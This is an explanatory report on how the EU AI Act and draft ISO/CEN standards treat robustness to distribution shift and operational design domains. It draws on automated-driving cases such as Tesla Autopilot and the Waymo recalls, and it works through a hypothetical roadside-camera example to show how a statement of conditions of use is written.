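# Operational design domains and robustness to distribution shift in AI conformity standards

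## What the AI Act and the draft standards say about robustness

Robustness is the ability of a system to keep its level of performance when conditions vary. In the European Union, it is a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants and software with a safety function in road traffic. The requirement comes from the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Most of the Act's duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, the organisation that places a system on the market or puts it into service under its own name. The organisation that uses the system is the deployer. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing technical standards that providers will be able to follow to show that they have met the Act's requirements.

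No system performs well in all conditions, so engineers claim robustness only for a written set of conditions. This practice is best known from automated driving, where the set is called the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the operating conditions under which a system is specifically designed to function. Outside driving, the practice is newer and the terms are less settled. Here, "stated domain" means the provider's written conditions of use for any AI system, given as attributes with limits. Drafts from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC use "domain of use" or "intended domain" for much the same thing.

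Operating conditions matter because AI systems that learn from examples tend to do best on inputs that resemble those examples. A distribution shift is a difference between the statistical make-up of the data a provider used to build or test a system and that of the data the system receives in use. For example, a roadside camera might use software to detect stopped vehicles on a motorway and alert a control room. If the provider trained and tested the software on dry, well-lit roads, its test score is weak evidence of how well it will work on a mountain pass in fog, and its output may give the control room no sign that conditions have changed.

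### Article 15 and recital 75

Article 15(1) of the Act requires providers to design and develop high-risk systems so that they reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently in those respects throughout their life cycle. The article sets no numerical threshold for "appropriate". Article 8 ties the requirements to a system's intended purpose and to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so the appropriate level for a motorway camera will differ from the level for exam-grading software. Because the consistency requirement covers the whole life cycle, a good test result before sale does not satisfy it if performance later declines.

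The fourth paragraph of the article, on robustness, requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies within the system or its operating environment, particularly where people or other systems interact with it. For the camera, a frozen video frame is a fault within the system, while glare from headlights on a wet road comes from the environment. Providers must take technical and organisational measures to achieve this resilience, which may include redundancy, backup plans and fail-safe plans. If a system continues to learn in service, they must also limit feedback loops, in which biased outputs become inputs to later operation.

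Neither distribution shift nor an operating domain appears by name in that paragraph. A broken sensor is clearly a fault, but a change in the mix of traffic, with every component working as designed, is less clearly an "inconsistency" in the environment. The duty of consistent performance in the first paragraph supports that reading.

Recital 75 of the AI Act adds "unexpected situations" to the list of things a system should withstand. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the head of an EU law, which guide its interpretation but create no duties on their own. As an example of a technical solution, Recital 75 gives a mechanism that lets the system safely interrupt its operation when it meets certain anomalies or "when operation takes place outside certain predetermined boundaries". This is very close to the logic of an ODD, because somebody must set the boundaries beforehand and the system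 or its operator must be able to tell when it has crossed one.

There must also be a safe state to fall back to. If a camera stops reporting detections in fog without warning, the control room's screen looks the same as it would for an empty road, so the safe state would have to include an explicit signal that detection has stopped. The recital gives such mechanisms only as examples, so a provider can choose another approach, but a provider that sets no boundaries would have trouble showing what its system does beyond them.

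### Intended purpose

The provider sets those boundaries largely by specifying the system's intended purpose. Article 3 of the Act defines this as the use for which the provider means the system, including the specific context and conditions of use. The instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and the technical documentation all count as evidence of it. Part 1 of CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a May 2026 draft standard on logging, repeats the definition almost word for word.

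The intended purpose depends on sales material as well as the technical file, so a stated domain protects a provider only if the two agree. Suppose the technical file for the camera limits its use to visibility above 150 metres, while the brochure promises detection "in any weather". An assessor could reasonably hold the provider to the brochure.

Intended purpose also helps determine whether the Act's high-risk duties apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrows the meaning of "safety component". According to its recitals, a system fulfils a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property. A camera sold to warn of stopped vehicles would very likely qualify, but the same hardware sold solely to make traffic flow more efficiently might not.

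Once the system is in service, an authority or the provider can check its logs against the definition. CEN's logging draft describes traceability as the ability to reconstruct enough of the system's functioning from automatically generated logs for either of them to verify that it operated "within the boundaries of its intended purpose". This is possible only if the logs record the relevant conditions. If the camera's log includes alarms and times but no estimate of visibility, nobody can establish afterwards whether a missed vehicle was inside the stated domain.

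### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

A harmonised standard is a European standard that a body such as CEN or CENELEC writes at the European Commission's request. Following it is voluntary, and a provider may justify its own methods instead. The standard has no special legal force when the standards body publishes it. The Commission first assesses whether the text satisfies the requirements it aims to cover and, if so, publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal of the European Union. Under Article 40 of the Act, a high-risk system that conforms to the standard is from then on presumed to conform to the legal requirements the standard covers, which are set out in an annex to the standard. The provider no longer has to argue from first principles that its methods are good enough, and an authority that disagrees has to show where they fall short.

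The European Commission requested these standards in its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), which replaced a request from 2023. The decision lists ten subjects, from risk management to conformity assessment, and robustness is the seventh. Item 2.7 of Annex II, the two-sentence instruction on robustness, requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 15(4)" but gives no definition, metric or threshold.

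The item on accuracy, just above the one on robustness, is much more detailed. In it, the European Commission defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task it was designed for, and asks for standards that require providers to select, declare and reliably measure accuracy metrics. On robustness, the drafters of the standard have almost complete discretion within the general requirements that apply to all ten subjects. For example, a harmonised standard must, where applicable, include methods for verification and testing and objectively verifiable criteria.

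Two of the general requirements limit how far a European robustness standard could borrow from ISO and IEC. Harmonised standards may build on international ones only where these are compatible with the purpose and approach of the Act. And a clause that only refers to another standard does not count as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. A European standard that just pointed to an ISO document for its test method would therefore not provide a presumption of conformity on that point.

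### The state of the drafts

The request was dated about ten weeks before its deadline of 31 August 2025. CEN and CENELEC, which had reported significant delays in September 2024, missed that deadline. The EU responded by postponing the Act's high-risk duties in Regulation 2026/1744, published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026. The regulation's recitals list the late standards among the causes of a heavier compliance burden than expected. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the Act's list of high-risk uses, which would cover the roadside camera, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety law already regulates.

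In October 2026, EN 18286, on quality management, became the first standard that the Commission cited in support of the AI Act. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reported in February that the draft had drawn 1,288 comments and failed its public enquiry, the stage at which national standards bodies comment and vote. JTC 21, the CEN-CENELEC committee on AI, revised the draft, and the standard was in print by July. It covers a provider's management processes under Article 17 and gives no presumption that any system is robust.

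An early call for experts, StandICT.eu's *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, describes a single "AI Trustworthiness Framework" that was to cover five items of the request: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. JTC 21 then split the framework in two, and the second half became prEN 18229-2, "Accuracy and robustness" ("prEN" marks a draft European standard). The German standards institute's project record, DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, gives its start date as 15 May 2025. The Serbian standards institute's record, ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), shows a comment period closing on 6 January 2026. According to ETUC, the working group reviewed the last requests for reconsideration on 28 and 30 January, and the final text was due to go to the Commission in February, the last step before public enquiry.

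The structure then changed again, and on 28 May 2026 Part 1 went to enquiry as a standard on logging alone. In July, *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from the Luxembourg standards portal Portail Qualité, listed transparency as Part 2 and human oversight as Part 3, with no part for accuracy or robustness. Those two subjects then returned as Part 4, "Accuracy", and Part 5, "Robustness", both of which DIN lists as starting on 4 August 2026. These records give no reason for the split.

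The current DIN entry for Part 2 still has the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", and offers a draft edition dated January 2027. Its abstract, however, describes a document on transparency, which is also the title in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* listing. A buyer looking for the robustness text who goes by the title alone will very likely get the wrong document.

No text of Part 5 was public in early December 2026. Part 1 is due to be published on 30 May 2027, a year after it entered enquiry. At that pace, Part 5 would need to have entered enquiry already to be published by the time the first high-risk duties apply, and citation in the Official Journal would come later still. Part 5 may move faster, since the working group had a nearly final text on robustness in January 2026. The Commission's request will expire on 28 February 2027, before the work is done, unless the Commission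 extends or replaces it. A provider of a system like the roadside camera should plan to demonstrate robustness without a presumption of conformity.

Outsiders cannot easily follow the drafting. ETUC notes that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards bodies. A non-governmental organisation complained about this to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. According to the Ombudsman, the Commission said during the inquiry that JTC 21 members share minutes and participant lists among themselves, and that data protection and copyright prevent wider release of the minutes. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in March 2024 that there is an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards, but the Ombudsman observed that the ruling covered finished standards and did not settle whether documents produced during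 drafting must be disclosed.

In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to use the means at its disposal to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and published this request two days later as *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). Her suggestions do not oblige CEN or CENELEC to release the draft of Part 5.

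Until a robustness standard is cited, providers have to work from substitutes. The most useful is ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, a draft international standard on statistical methods for assessing the robustness of neural networks. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2023), an overview from the same series, became a European technical report in December 2023. The Spanish AI regulator, AESIA, has issued practical guidance on robustness.

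| Document | Status | Bearing on robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Draft of 8 December 2025; ballot open to 27 April 2026; subject to change | Definitions, test methods, rules for thresholds |
| CEN/CLC ISO/IEC TR 24029-1 | Technical report, December 2023 | Overview, without requirements |
| prEN 18229-1, logging | Enquiry draft, May 2026 | Intended purpose; records of operation within it |
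| prEN 18228, risk management | Draft, still in development in July 2026 | Identifying and treating risks, including those from failures |
| EN 18286, quality management | Published; cited October 2026 | Management processes only |
| Spanish regulator's guide | Non-binding guidance | Practical advice for providers |

### Robustness and the kinds of shift

The Act does not define robustness, so the ISO draft matters more than a draft normally would. DIS 24029-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025) defines a robust AI system as one whose performance stays at the same level "under any circumstances". Robustness in this sense depends on how much performance drops, whatever the starting level. If the camera finds 95% of stopped vehicles in clear daylight and 91% in rain, its performance drops by 4 percentage points. A worse camera that finds 60% in both has no drop, so it is perfectly robust to rain even though it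 is too inaccurate to be useful. This is a good reason for Article 15 to require accuracy as well as robustness.

The draft also allows organisational measures to contribute to robustness. A system may hand control to a human operator when it detects certain conditions, and the assessment can then measure how reliably it detects them. This fits the Act's reference to "technical and organisational measures". For example, a camera that fails in fog may still be part of a robust arrangement if it detects the fog and somebody in the control room takes over.

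Conditions can vary in statistically different ways, and a provider needs to know which kind it is dealing with, because the remedies differ. Write *x* for an input and *y* for the correct answer. Three kinds of distribution shift are standard in machine learning:

- A shift in inputs, or covariate shift, changes how often different inputs occur, P(*x*), while the correct answer for any given input stays the same. Example: the camera meets fog that was rare in its training footage.
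- A shift in class frequencies, or label shift, changes how common each answer is, P(*y*), while the members of each class look as they did before. Example: new emergency lay-bys make stopped vehicles in live lanes ten times rarer.
- A shift in the relation between input and correct answer, or concept shift, changes P(*y* | *x*). Example: the road authority reclassifies the hard shoulder as a live lane, so a car parked there, which used to be no cause for an alarm, now is one.

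Label shift is easy to underrate because a model can become much less useful even when its detection and false-alarm rates are the same as in testing. Suppose the camera detects 95% of stopped vehicles and raises a false alarm on one in every 1,000 clips that show none. On a road where one clip in 1,000 shows a stopped vehicle, a million clips produce 950 true alarms and 999 false ones, so about half of all alarms are real. Once the lay-bys have cut stopped vehicles to one clip in 10,000, the same rates produce 95 true alarms and about 1,000 false ones per million clips. Only about 9% of alarms are then real, and the operators may start to ignore them.

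Concept shift is also difficult because retesting on the stored test set won't reveal it. The set still has the old labels, so the system will score as well as it did before. Detecting the shift requires newly labelled data.

The ISO/IEC draft instead classifies shifts by their source. It distinguishes synthetic shifts, such as an artificial loss of image clarity, from natural ones, such as small changes in pixel intensity, and adds a general category for other real-world changes in the place of use. The specific examples all concern inputs, so a provider who tested only against them would cover covariate shift but could miss the other two kinds. Covariate shift and the other two kinds may each appear suddenly, when a system moves to a new site, or build up while it is in service, which is usually called drift.

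### Inside and outside the domain

No one can test a system "under any circumstances", and the drafters do not try. Directly after the definition, the ISO/IEC text introduces the domain, a region, defined by meaningful criteria, of all the inputs a system could theoretically receive. It then divides robustness into two properties, one for inputs inside the intended domain and one for inputs outside it.

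In-domain robustness concerns unusual conditions that belong to the intended domain. The draft's example is a speech recogniser designed for German as people speak it in Germany. Background chatter, a poor microphone and a corrupted audio file test its in-domain robustness. So do rare words, including English technical terms that have become part of German, because they are atypical but still within the intended domain.

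Out-of-domain robustness, which the draft calls "OOD robustness", concerns conditions that typically occur outside the domain. For the same recogniser, Austrian German is such a condition, since its vocabulary and pronunciation differ. Users can learn from tests on Austrian speakers what to expect if they use the product in Austria, though it is still not designed for use there. The assessor may choose one alternative domain or several, such as Austrian and Swiss German, or try to cover every form of German outside the intended domain.

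The significance of a large drop in performance therefore depends on whether it occurs inside or outside the stated domain. Suppose the camera's domain includes rain and excludes snow. If detection collapses in rain, the product fails in conditions its provider promised to cover. If it collapses in snow, the camera may still conform, and the main concern is then whether it safely stops operating outside its domain, as recital 75 discusses. ISO/IEC therefore require the organisation to define and document the intended domain and to record whether each assessment is in-domain or out-of-domain. Without that record, a claim that a system "is robust" has no definite meaning under the draft, even though the opening definition may suggest otherwise.

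The draft separates in-domain from out-of-domain robustness less clearly for distribution shift, which it places under both. The general clause puts data "distributed differently" under out-of-domain robustness, with the example of a speech system whose intended domain has equal numbers of male and female speakers but whose actual users are 80% men and 20% women. Yet the draft defines "distribution-shift robustness" in the subclause on in-domain assessment, next to robustness against deliberately deceptive inputs.

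The overlap is a practical problem as well as a drafting one. In the 80/20 example, the system was meant for every speaker, and only the proportions have changed. A stated domain that only limits attributes (speech in German, speakers of either sex) cannot be used to detect this change, because no individual input breaks a limit. The camera has the same problem if its stated domain includes both day and night, its test footage was 20% night, and traffic at the new site is mostly at night. A provider who wanted to explain away a poor result there could classify the test as "out-of-domain" and treat it as mere information for users. The provider could not do this if the stated domain also gave the expected proportions, because the mix in service could then be compared with them.

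## Operational design domains in automated driving and their transfer to other AI systems

An operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions that a driving automation system, or a single feature of one, is specifically designed for. This definition comes from SAE J3016, a vocabulary for driving automation from the engineering association SAE International. A note to the definition, which BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) reproduces, adds that the conditions can include restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of certain kinds of traffic or road.

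J3016 also sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human driver must supervise it constantly. At level 3, the system drives by itself, but a human must take over when the system alerts them. At level 4, the system can reach a safe stop without help. Levels 2 to 4 all have a limited ODD, and only a level 5 vehicle could drive anywhere. The limits can be tight. Standardland's glossary entry *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that operates only inside a defined area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

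### What an ODD does in driving

An ODD limits the developer's safety claim to defined conditions. The University of York's guidance divides this claim into three parts: the vehicle operates safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state, either by handing control to a driver or by bringing itself to a condition of minimum risk. A developer that cannot demonstrate enough safety within the conditions may have to restrict them further. The ODD is therefore a design choice as well as a description. If a vehicle performs poorly in heavy rain, its developer can improve the vehicle or exclude heavy rain from the ODD.

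The ODD also affects how a system is tested. ASAM, an automotive standards association, contrasts a slow shuttle on fixed urban routes, whose ODD includes pedestrians and cyclists, with a motorway system that drives only on dry, divided, four-lane roads. A person stepping off the kerb is a routine test for the shuttle, but for the motorway system it is mainly a test of how the vehicle behaves once its design assumptions no longer hold.

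Finally, the ODD determines when the system must hand over or stop. The vehicle compares surrounding conditions with the written limits and should predict when it will leave them early enough to act. It can then alert a human to take over, carry out a manoeuvre such as stopping at the roadside, or continue in a reduced mode, for example at lower speed.

### The ISO 34503 taxonomy

Developers need a common way to write all this down. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), better known as ISO 34503, provides one, mainly for levels 3 and 4. It sorts operating conditions into three groups, each with several layers of more detailed attributes:

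- Scenery is everything with a fixed location, such as roads, junctions, signs and special zones. A drawbridge counts as scenery even though it opens.
- Environmental conditions are weather, airborne particles, lighting and data connectivity.
- Dynamic elements are other road users and the vehicle itself, including its speed.

A short ODD for a hypothetical driverless airport bus could look like this. The rainfall and speed limits are ISO's own examples.

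| Group | Attribute | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Route | One mapped dual carriageway between terminal and car park |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Excluded where they change the lanes |
| Environment | Rain | Below 2.5 mm per hour |
| Environment | Lighting | Daylight only |
| Dynamic elements | Speed of the bus | Up to 70 km/h when dry, up to 40 km/h in rain |
| Dynamic elements | Other road users | Motor vehicles; no pedestrians or cyclists |

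A person or a sensor can check each limit, and some limits depend on others. The bus may drive in light rain or at 60 km/h, but if it does both at once, it has left its ODD. Limits can also include time, so a developer could allow up to two minutes of heavy rain.

Two of ISO's rules stop a developer from claiming less or more than it appears to. A developer that names a broad attribute also claims every narrower attribute under it, so if the table simply listed "rain", the ODD would include a cloudburst. A developer that names a zone claims everything inside it that it doesn't explicitly exclude. A robotaxi company that gives a city as its ODD also claims the city's roadworks and flooded underpasses unless it excludes them.

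ISO distinguishes the ODD, which specifies the conditions a vehicle is designed for, from the "target operational domain", which describes the place where it will operate. ISO acknowledges that no practical ODD will cover every attribute or occurrence in a real place, so it calls for an objectively defined boundary and fallback manoeuvres for when the vehicle crosses it. However, the standard does not include requirements for monitoring the attributes or basic test procedures for them. A developer can therefore follow the standard closely and still produce a vehicle that does not respond when it leaves its ODD.

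### Limits that nobody enforces

Tesla's Autopilot shows what can happen when a system's limits are mostly advisory. Autopilot is a level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigated it from 2021 to 2024. NHTSA staff reviewed 956 crashes, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), which closed the main investigation. They excluded 489 for reasons such as insufficient data or another vehicle being at fault, and sorted the other 467 into three types.

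| Type of crash | In the investigation | In cars that already had the recall remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Car hit a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path | 211 | 9 |
| Car left the road in low traction, such as on wet roads | 145 | 6 |
| Driver switched off the automatic steering without noticing | 111 | 5 |
| Total | 467 | 20 |

The low-traction crashes are the most relevant to ODDs because drivers could use Autopilot in conditions where Tesla advised against it. NHTSA found that cars had left the road with Autopilot engaged in these conditions, but it does not give the number.

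The frontal crashes, which included 13 fatal ones with 14 deaths, had more to do with attention. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 109 of them for which investigators could determine how long the hazard was visible. In 59, an attentive driver would have seen the hazard for at least five seconds. NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak checks on the driver with a very permissive system. These figures cannot be used to estimate how many lives an enforced ODD would have saved, because they only count crashes and NHTSA warns that Tesla does not learn of every crash.

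Tesla recalled about two million cars in December 2023. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five problems that the recall addressed, including that drivers could engage Autopilot off the highway. Tesla's remedy demanded more attention from drivers approaching traffic controls on such roads, but they could still engage the system there. Another part of the remedy was off by default in recalled cars, and drivers could switch it on or off while driving. By May 2024, NHTSA had counted 20 crashes in cars with the remedy installed and had opened a new inquiry into whether it was adequate. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, told Fortune (2024) that he "struggled to believe" much analysis had gone into proving that the changes would improve safety.

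A roadside camera could have the same weakness. If its instructions rule out use when visibility is below 150 metres, but nothing measures visibility, enforcing the limit depends entirely on an operator noticing the fog.

### Conditions that vehicles handled badly

Automatic enforcement requires the system to recognise that conditions have changed. Tesla's more capable driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving, relies only on cameras, and Tesla added software to detect when their view is degraded. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) identified nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne obscurants. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its view, or alerted the driver only immediately before impact. According to Tesla's own analysis, a later update to the detector might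 have affected three of the nine. NHTSA moved the case to the next stage of investigation in March 2026. Nine crashes is few for 2.4 million cars, but gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting.

Waymo's driverless taxis have no driver to take over. On 20 April 2026, an empty one reached a flooded road in San Antonio. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), it detected potentially impassable water, slowed down and carried on. The Next Web (2026) reported that nobody was hurt. The fault was in how the software responded to the water it had detected. Waymo tightened its weather restrictions the same day, which in effect narrowed the operational design domain while engineers worked on the software.

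In June 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 vehicles that could enter closed construction zones, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalling 3,900 Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Closed Construction Zones* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) says a vehicle could do so because it failed to recognise the zone or put too much weight on avoiding other hazards on the freeway. The problem came back in the autumn. In *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, Rivers (2026) counts eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without a collision or injury.

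California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then stopped freeway trips everywhere and recalled its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. At the end of November, the only remedy was to keep the cars off freeways.

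Waymo's overall record may still be good. Rivers also reports that, according to the company, its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. But a good average can hide poor performance in one condition, so an assessor needs results for each important condition in the stated domain as well as the overall results.

Waymo could withdraw from flooded roads within a day because it owns and operates every affected vehicle. Under the AI Act, the provider and the deployer are often different organisations. A camera manufacturer that discovers a problem with fog therefore needs a way to reach each road authority that uses its cameras, and either restrict the software remotely or persuade the authority to stop relying on it.

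### Koopman's objection

Koopman also argued more broadly, in *The Heavy Tail Safety Ceiling* (2018), that developers cannot make a vehicle safe merely by driving it and fixing the failures they find, because the real world contains too many kinds of rare event. Even if each kind is extremely unlikely, a vehicle may meet one or another fairly often. If there are 10,000 kinds, and a car meets each about once in 10 million miles, it will meet one about every 1,000 miles. If engineers fix the failures caused by 100 of these kinds, the car will still meet one of the others about every 1,010 miles.

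A vehicle can be inside every limit of its operational design domain (ODD) and still face something that nobody imagined. An ODD might specify a dry motorway, daylight and light traffic, but a mattress can still fall off a lorry in those conditions. Engineers treat the ability to notice and respond to such things separately from the ODD, and call it "object and event detection and response".

Defenders of ODDs can reply that nobody expects the list to be complete. ISO 34503 describes defining an ODD as an iterative process in which developers add and remove attributes, and the vehicle is expected to monitor conditions while it drives. The San Antonio flood supports this reply, since Waymo revised its restrictions within hours. The roadworks support it less, because the problem returned months after the first recall. A monitor that checks listed attributes also cannot detect an unlisted one,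 so it protects only against foreseen ways of leaving the ODD. To handle unforeseen ones, the system needs some general means of recognising unfamiliar inputs. Koopman reached much the same conclusion in 2018, arguing that vehicles must be able to detect that they are facing a surprise.

The documented cases involve ordinary conditions. Wet roads, glare, floods and roadworks would all fit into the ISO taxonomy, which even has an entry for mobile work zones. This evidence suggests that developers would at first gain more from enforcing obvious limits than from adding more conditions to the taxonomy. However, the evidence is skewed because regulators open investigations when they see a pattern, so accidents with one-off causes are less likely to be investigated.

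### Aviation, vehicle components and neural networks

In aviation, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has adopted the ODD and made it more precise. Its concept paper on machine learning, whose second issue appeared in 2024, applies the term to the component that contains the machine-learning model and uses a separate term, "operational domain", for the system as a whole. For example, an aircraft may fly at night and in cloud, while its camera-based landing aid works only by day and within a few kilometres of a runway.

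EASA's ODD covers the distribution of each operating parameter as well as its range. The distribution makes it possible to identify a change in how often values occur within the range, which limits alone would not reveal. In November 2025, EASA included its approach in a formal regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07.

The specification ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers the safety of AI components in cars. Engineers who apply an ODD to such a component must translate road conditions into properties of the component's input. Light rain, for example, reaches a vision model as droplets on the lens, reflections and lower contrast. Two cameras in the same rain may therefore pass very different inputs to the same model.

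ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2022), a draft of ISO/IEC 24029-2, defines a domain without reference to vehicles, as the set of possible inputs to a neural network, characterised by attributes of the environment. The standard concerns formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about what a network will do. For instance, an engineer might prove that a network which recognises a car in one photograph will still recognise it after any rotation of up to 5 degrees. Such a proof needs bounds because it covers only a precisely defined set of inputs.

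The draft's face detection example gives useful bounds: faces of at least 40 by 40 pixels, with more than 70% of the face visible, and performance that declines beyond certain viewing angles. Each of these describes the input and is clearly related to how hard the task is. Under the draft, training data should also be representative of the data the network will receive in use.

### Eight terms for a domain

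The vocabulary has become confusing as each field has adapted the idea. ISO/IEC's *Terminology and concepts for domain engineering of AI systems* (2024), a proposal for technical specification TS 25566, gives an open-ended list of overlapping terms: data domain, validation domain, operational domain, intended domain of use, design envelope, operating conditions, context of use and intended use. According to the proposal, some standards use the same word with different meanings, and others use different words for the same thing.

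European regulation is one reason for the project, which the proposal calls especially relevant to EU countries because of the Commission's standardisation request. The proposal also suggests joint work with JTC 21. The planned schedule ran to December 2026, but ISO lists the specification at stage 20.00, which means the project is registered but the committee still has to produce a committee draft, so providers will have to define their own terms for now.

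Three ideas are particularly easy to confuse. The roadside camera shows the difference.

| | What it describes | What determines it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | The use for which the provider means the system | Instructions, sales material and technical documentation | Warning a control room of stopped vehicles on motorways |
| ODD, or stated domain | The conditions in which the system is designed to work | The provider's engineering decisions | Day and night, rain but no snow, visibility above 150 metres |
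| Training-data domain | The conditions in the data from which the model learned | What the provider happened to collect or buy | Mostly dry roads in daylight |

Problems arise where the intended purpose, the stated domain and the training data differ. If the intended purpose is wider than the stated domain, the provider is selling the camera for conditions it was not designed for. If the stated domain is wider than the training data, as it is here, the provider is relying on the model to work in rain and darkness, which are rare in the training data. It may do so, but only tests in those conditions can show whether it does. Training data that extend beyond the stated domain are usually harmless.

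### Systems without physical surroundings

Weather does not affect many high-risk systems under the AI Act, but their providers can still limit the conditions of use. For example, the provider of software that ranks CVs for a recruiter could limit it to machine-readable CVs in German or English, one to six pages long, for office jobs in one country. These limits look much like an ODD, and in some ways they are better than a car's. Software can check the language and length of a CV almost perfectly before ranking it, whereas a car has to estimate visibility while driving through fog. The fallback is also easier, because a CV outside the limits can go to a human recruiter, who has days to read it, while a driver may have seconds to take over.

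A provider of such software also needs a baseline for its other duties. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks that apply to any kind of technology. Under technical robustness they list seven methods, including drift detection and a fallback to human control. Both of these require a baseline, because someone has to decide what drift is measured against and which cases go to a human. The provider will have to write these decisions down, whether or not it calls them a domain.

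The case against using ODDs for other AI systems is that limits on operating conditions may be less useful for predicting performance than they are in driving. Engineers understand why fog makes a stopped car harder to see, so they can infer something about performance from a limit on visibility. The length of a CV, however, indicates very little about whether software will rank its author fairly. The ranking may depend instead on phrasing, an unusual career or a foreign qualification, which have no natural unit or threshold. The ISO/IEC draft acknowledges part of this difficulty, namely that meaningful limits are harder to define where individual input features have no meaning of their own. Limits on inputs also would not detect concept shift, such as when an employer starts to look for different skills.

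Excluding people from a domain also has a different moral weight from excluding road conditions. If a robotaxi will not drive in snow, some people have to travel another way. If a provider finds that its software ranks people with career breaks badly and excludes them from the stated domain, the robustness figures will improve, but many parents and people who have been ill will go through a separate process. The provider should have to show that this process is at least as good, because narrowing the domain could otherwise stop the failure from being measured without fixing it.

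A domain is harder to define when inputs are open-ended. The ISO/IEC draft notes that the number of valid English sentences is infinite, and suggests maximum sentence length as one attribute of a text domain. That limit makes the domain finite but still unmanageably large, since 20 words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 10,000 give 10^80 combinations. A one-megapixel colour image can take any of 256^3,000,000 values, a number with over seven million digits. Face detection has a usable domain because face size and viewing angle predict performance. Nobody has a similarly short list of predictors for a general-purpose chatbot, whose users may ask about anything, in any style, with any motive.

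On balance, the idea carries over to CV ranking, provided that the statement covers more than the file format. It should also describe the kinds of job, the applicant population and its expected proportions, and the hiring criteria against which the provider tested the software, and it needs a date because criteria change. A general-purpose chatbot comes with no such statement. A company that builds a chatbot into a recruitment tool can write a statement for the tool, since the tool has a definite use, and the AI Act's robustness duty applies to the high-risk tool in any case. For the chatbot on its own, a provider can list the tasks and languages it has tested, but users will constantly go beyond that list, and the software will often be unable to detect when they do.

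## Writing the statement of conditions of use

A statement of conditions of use is the document where a provider records its system's stated domain. It may be as short as a table and a page of notes. No standard format exists yet. In NP 26741, a proposal for one, ISO/IEC report that descriptions of AI systems for conformity assessment vary in structure, terminology and level of detail, which makes assessments harder to plan and compare.

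Several provisions of the AI Act together require most of the contents of a statement of conditions of use, although the Act does not require a document by that name. A provider can therefore write the contents once and reuse them. Writing the statement takes seven steps.

| Step | What the provider writes down | Main link to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Purpose | What the system does, where, and what follows from its output | Article 3(12); Annex IV, point 1 |
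| 2. Attributes | Properties of the input, users, site and equipment that can change performance | Article 10(4), on the setting of use |
| 3. Limits | A range or a list of values for each attribute | Article 13(3)(b)(vi) and Annex IV, point 3, on input specifications |
| 4. Combinations | Values that the system can handle separately but not together | Article 13(3)(b)(ii), on circumstances that affect performance |
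| 5. Frequencies | How often the provider expects each condition | Article 10(3), on the statistical properties of data |
| 6. Observation | Who or what will measure each attribute in service | Article 13(3)(f), on logs |
| 7. Beyond the limits | Foreseeable conditions and uses outside the domain, and the response to each | Articles 3(13) and 13(3)(b)(iii), on foreseeable misuse |

The hypothetical roadside camera shows how the steps work. It now watches 200 metres of motorway and closes a blocked lane itself, by lighting a red cross above the lane, instead of only alerting a control room. From here on, a single set of figures replaces the looser ones used earlier, such as the 150-metre visibility limit.

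### Purpose and attributes

The provider first states, in a sentence or two, that the camera's intended purpose is to detect stopped vehicles on motorways and close the lane until a control-room operator reopens it. The provider includes the lane closure because it determines the effect of an error. If the camera misses a vehicle, the lane stays open and other drivers keep heading towards it, while a false alarm closes the lane unnecessarily.

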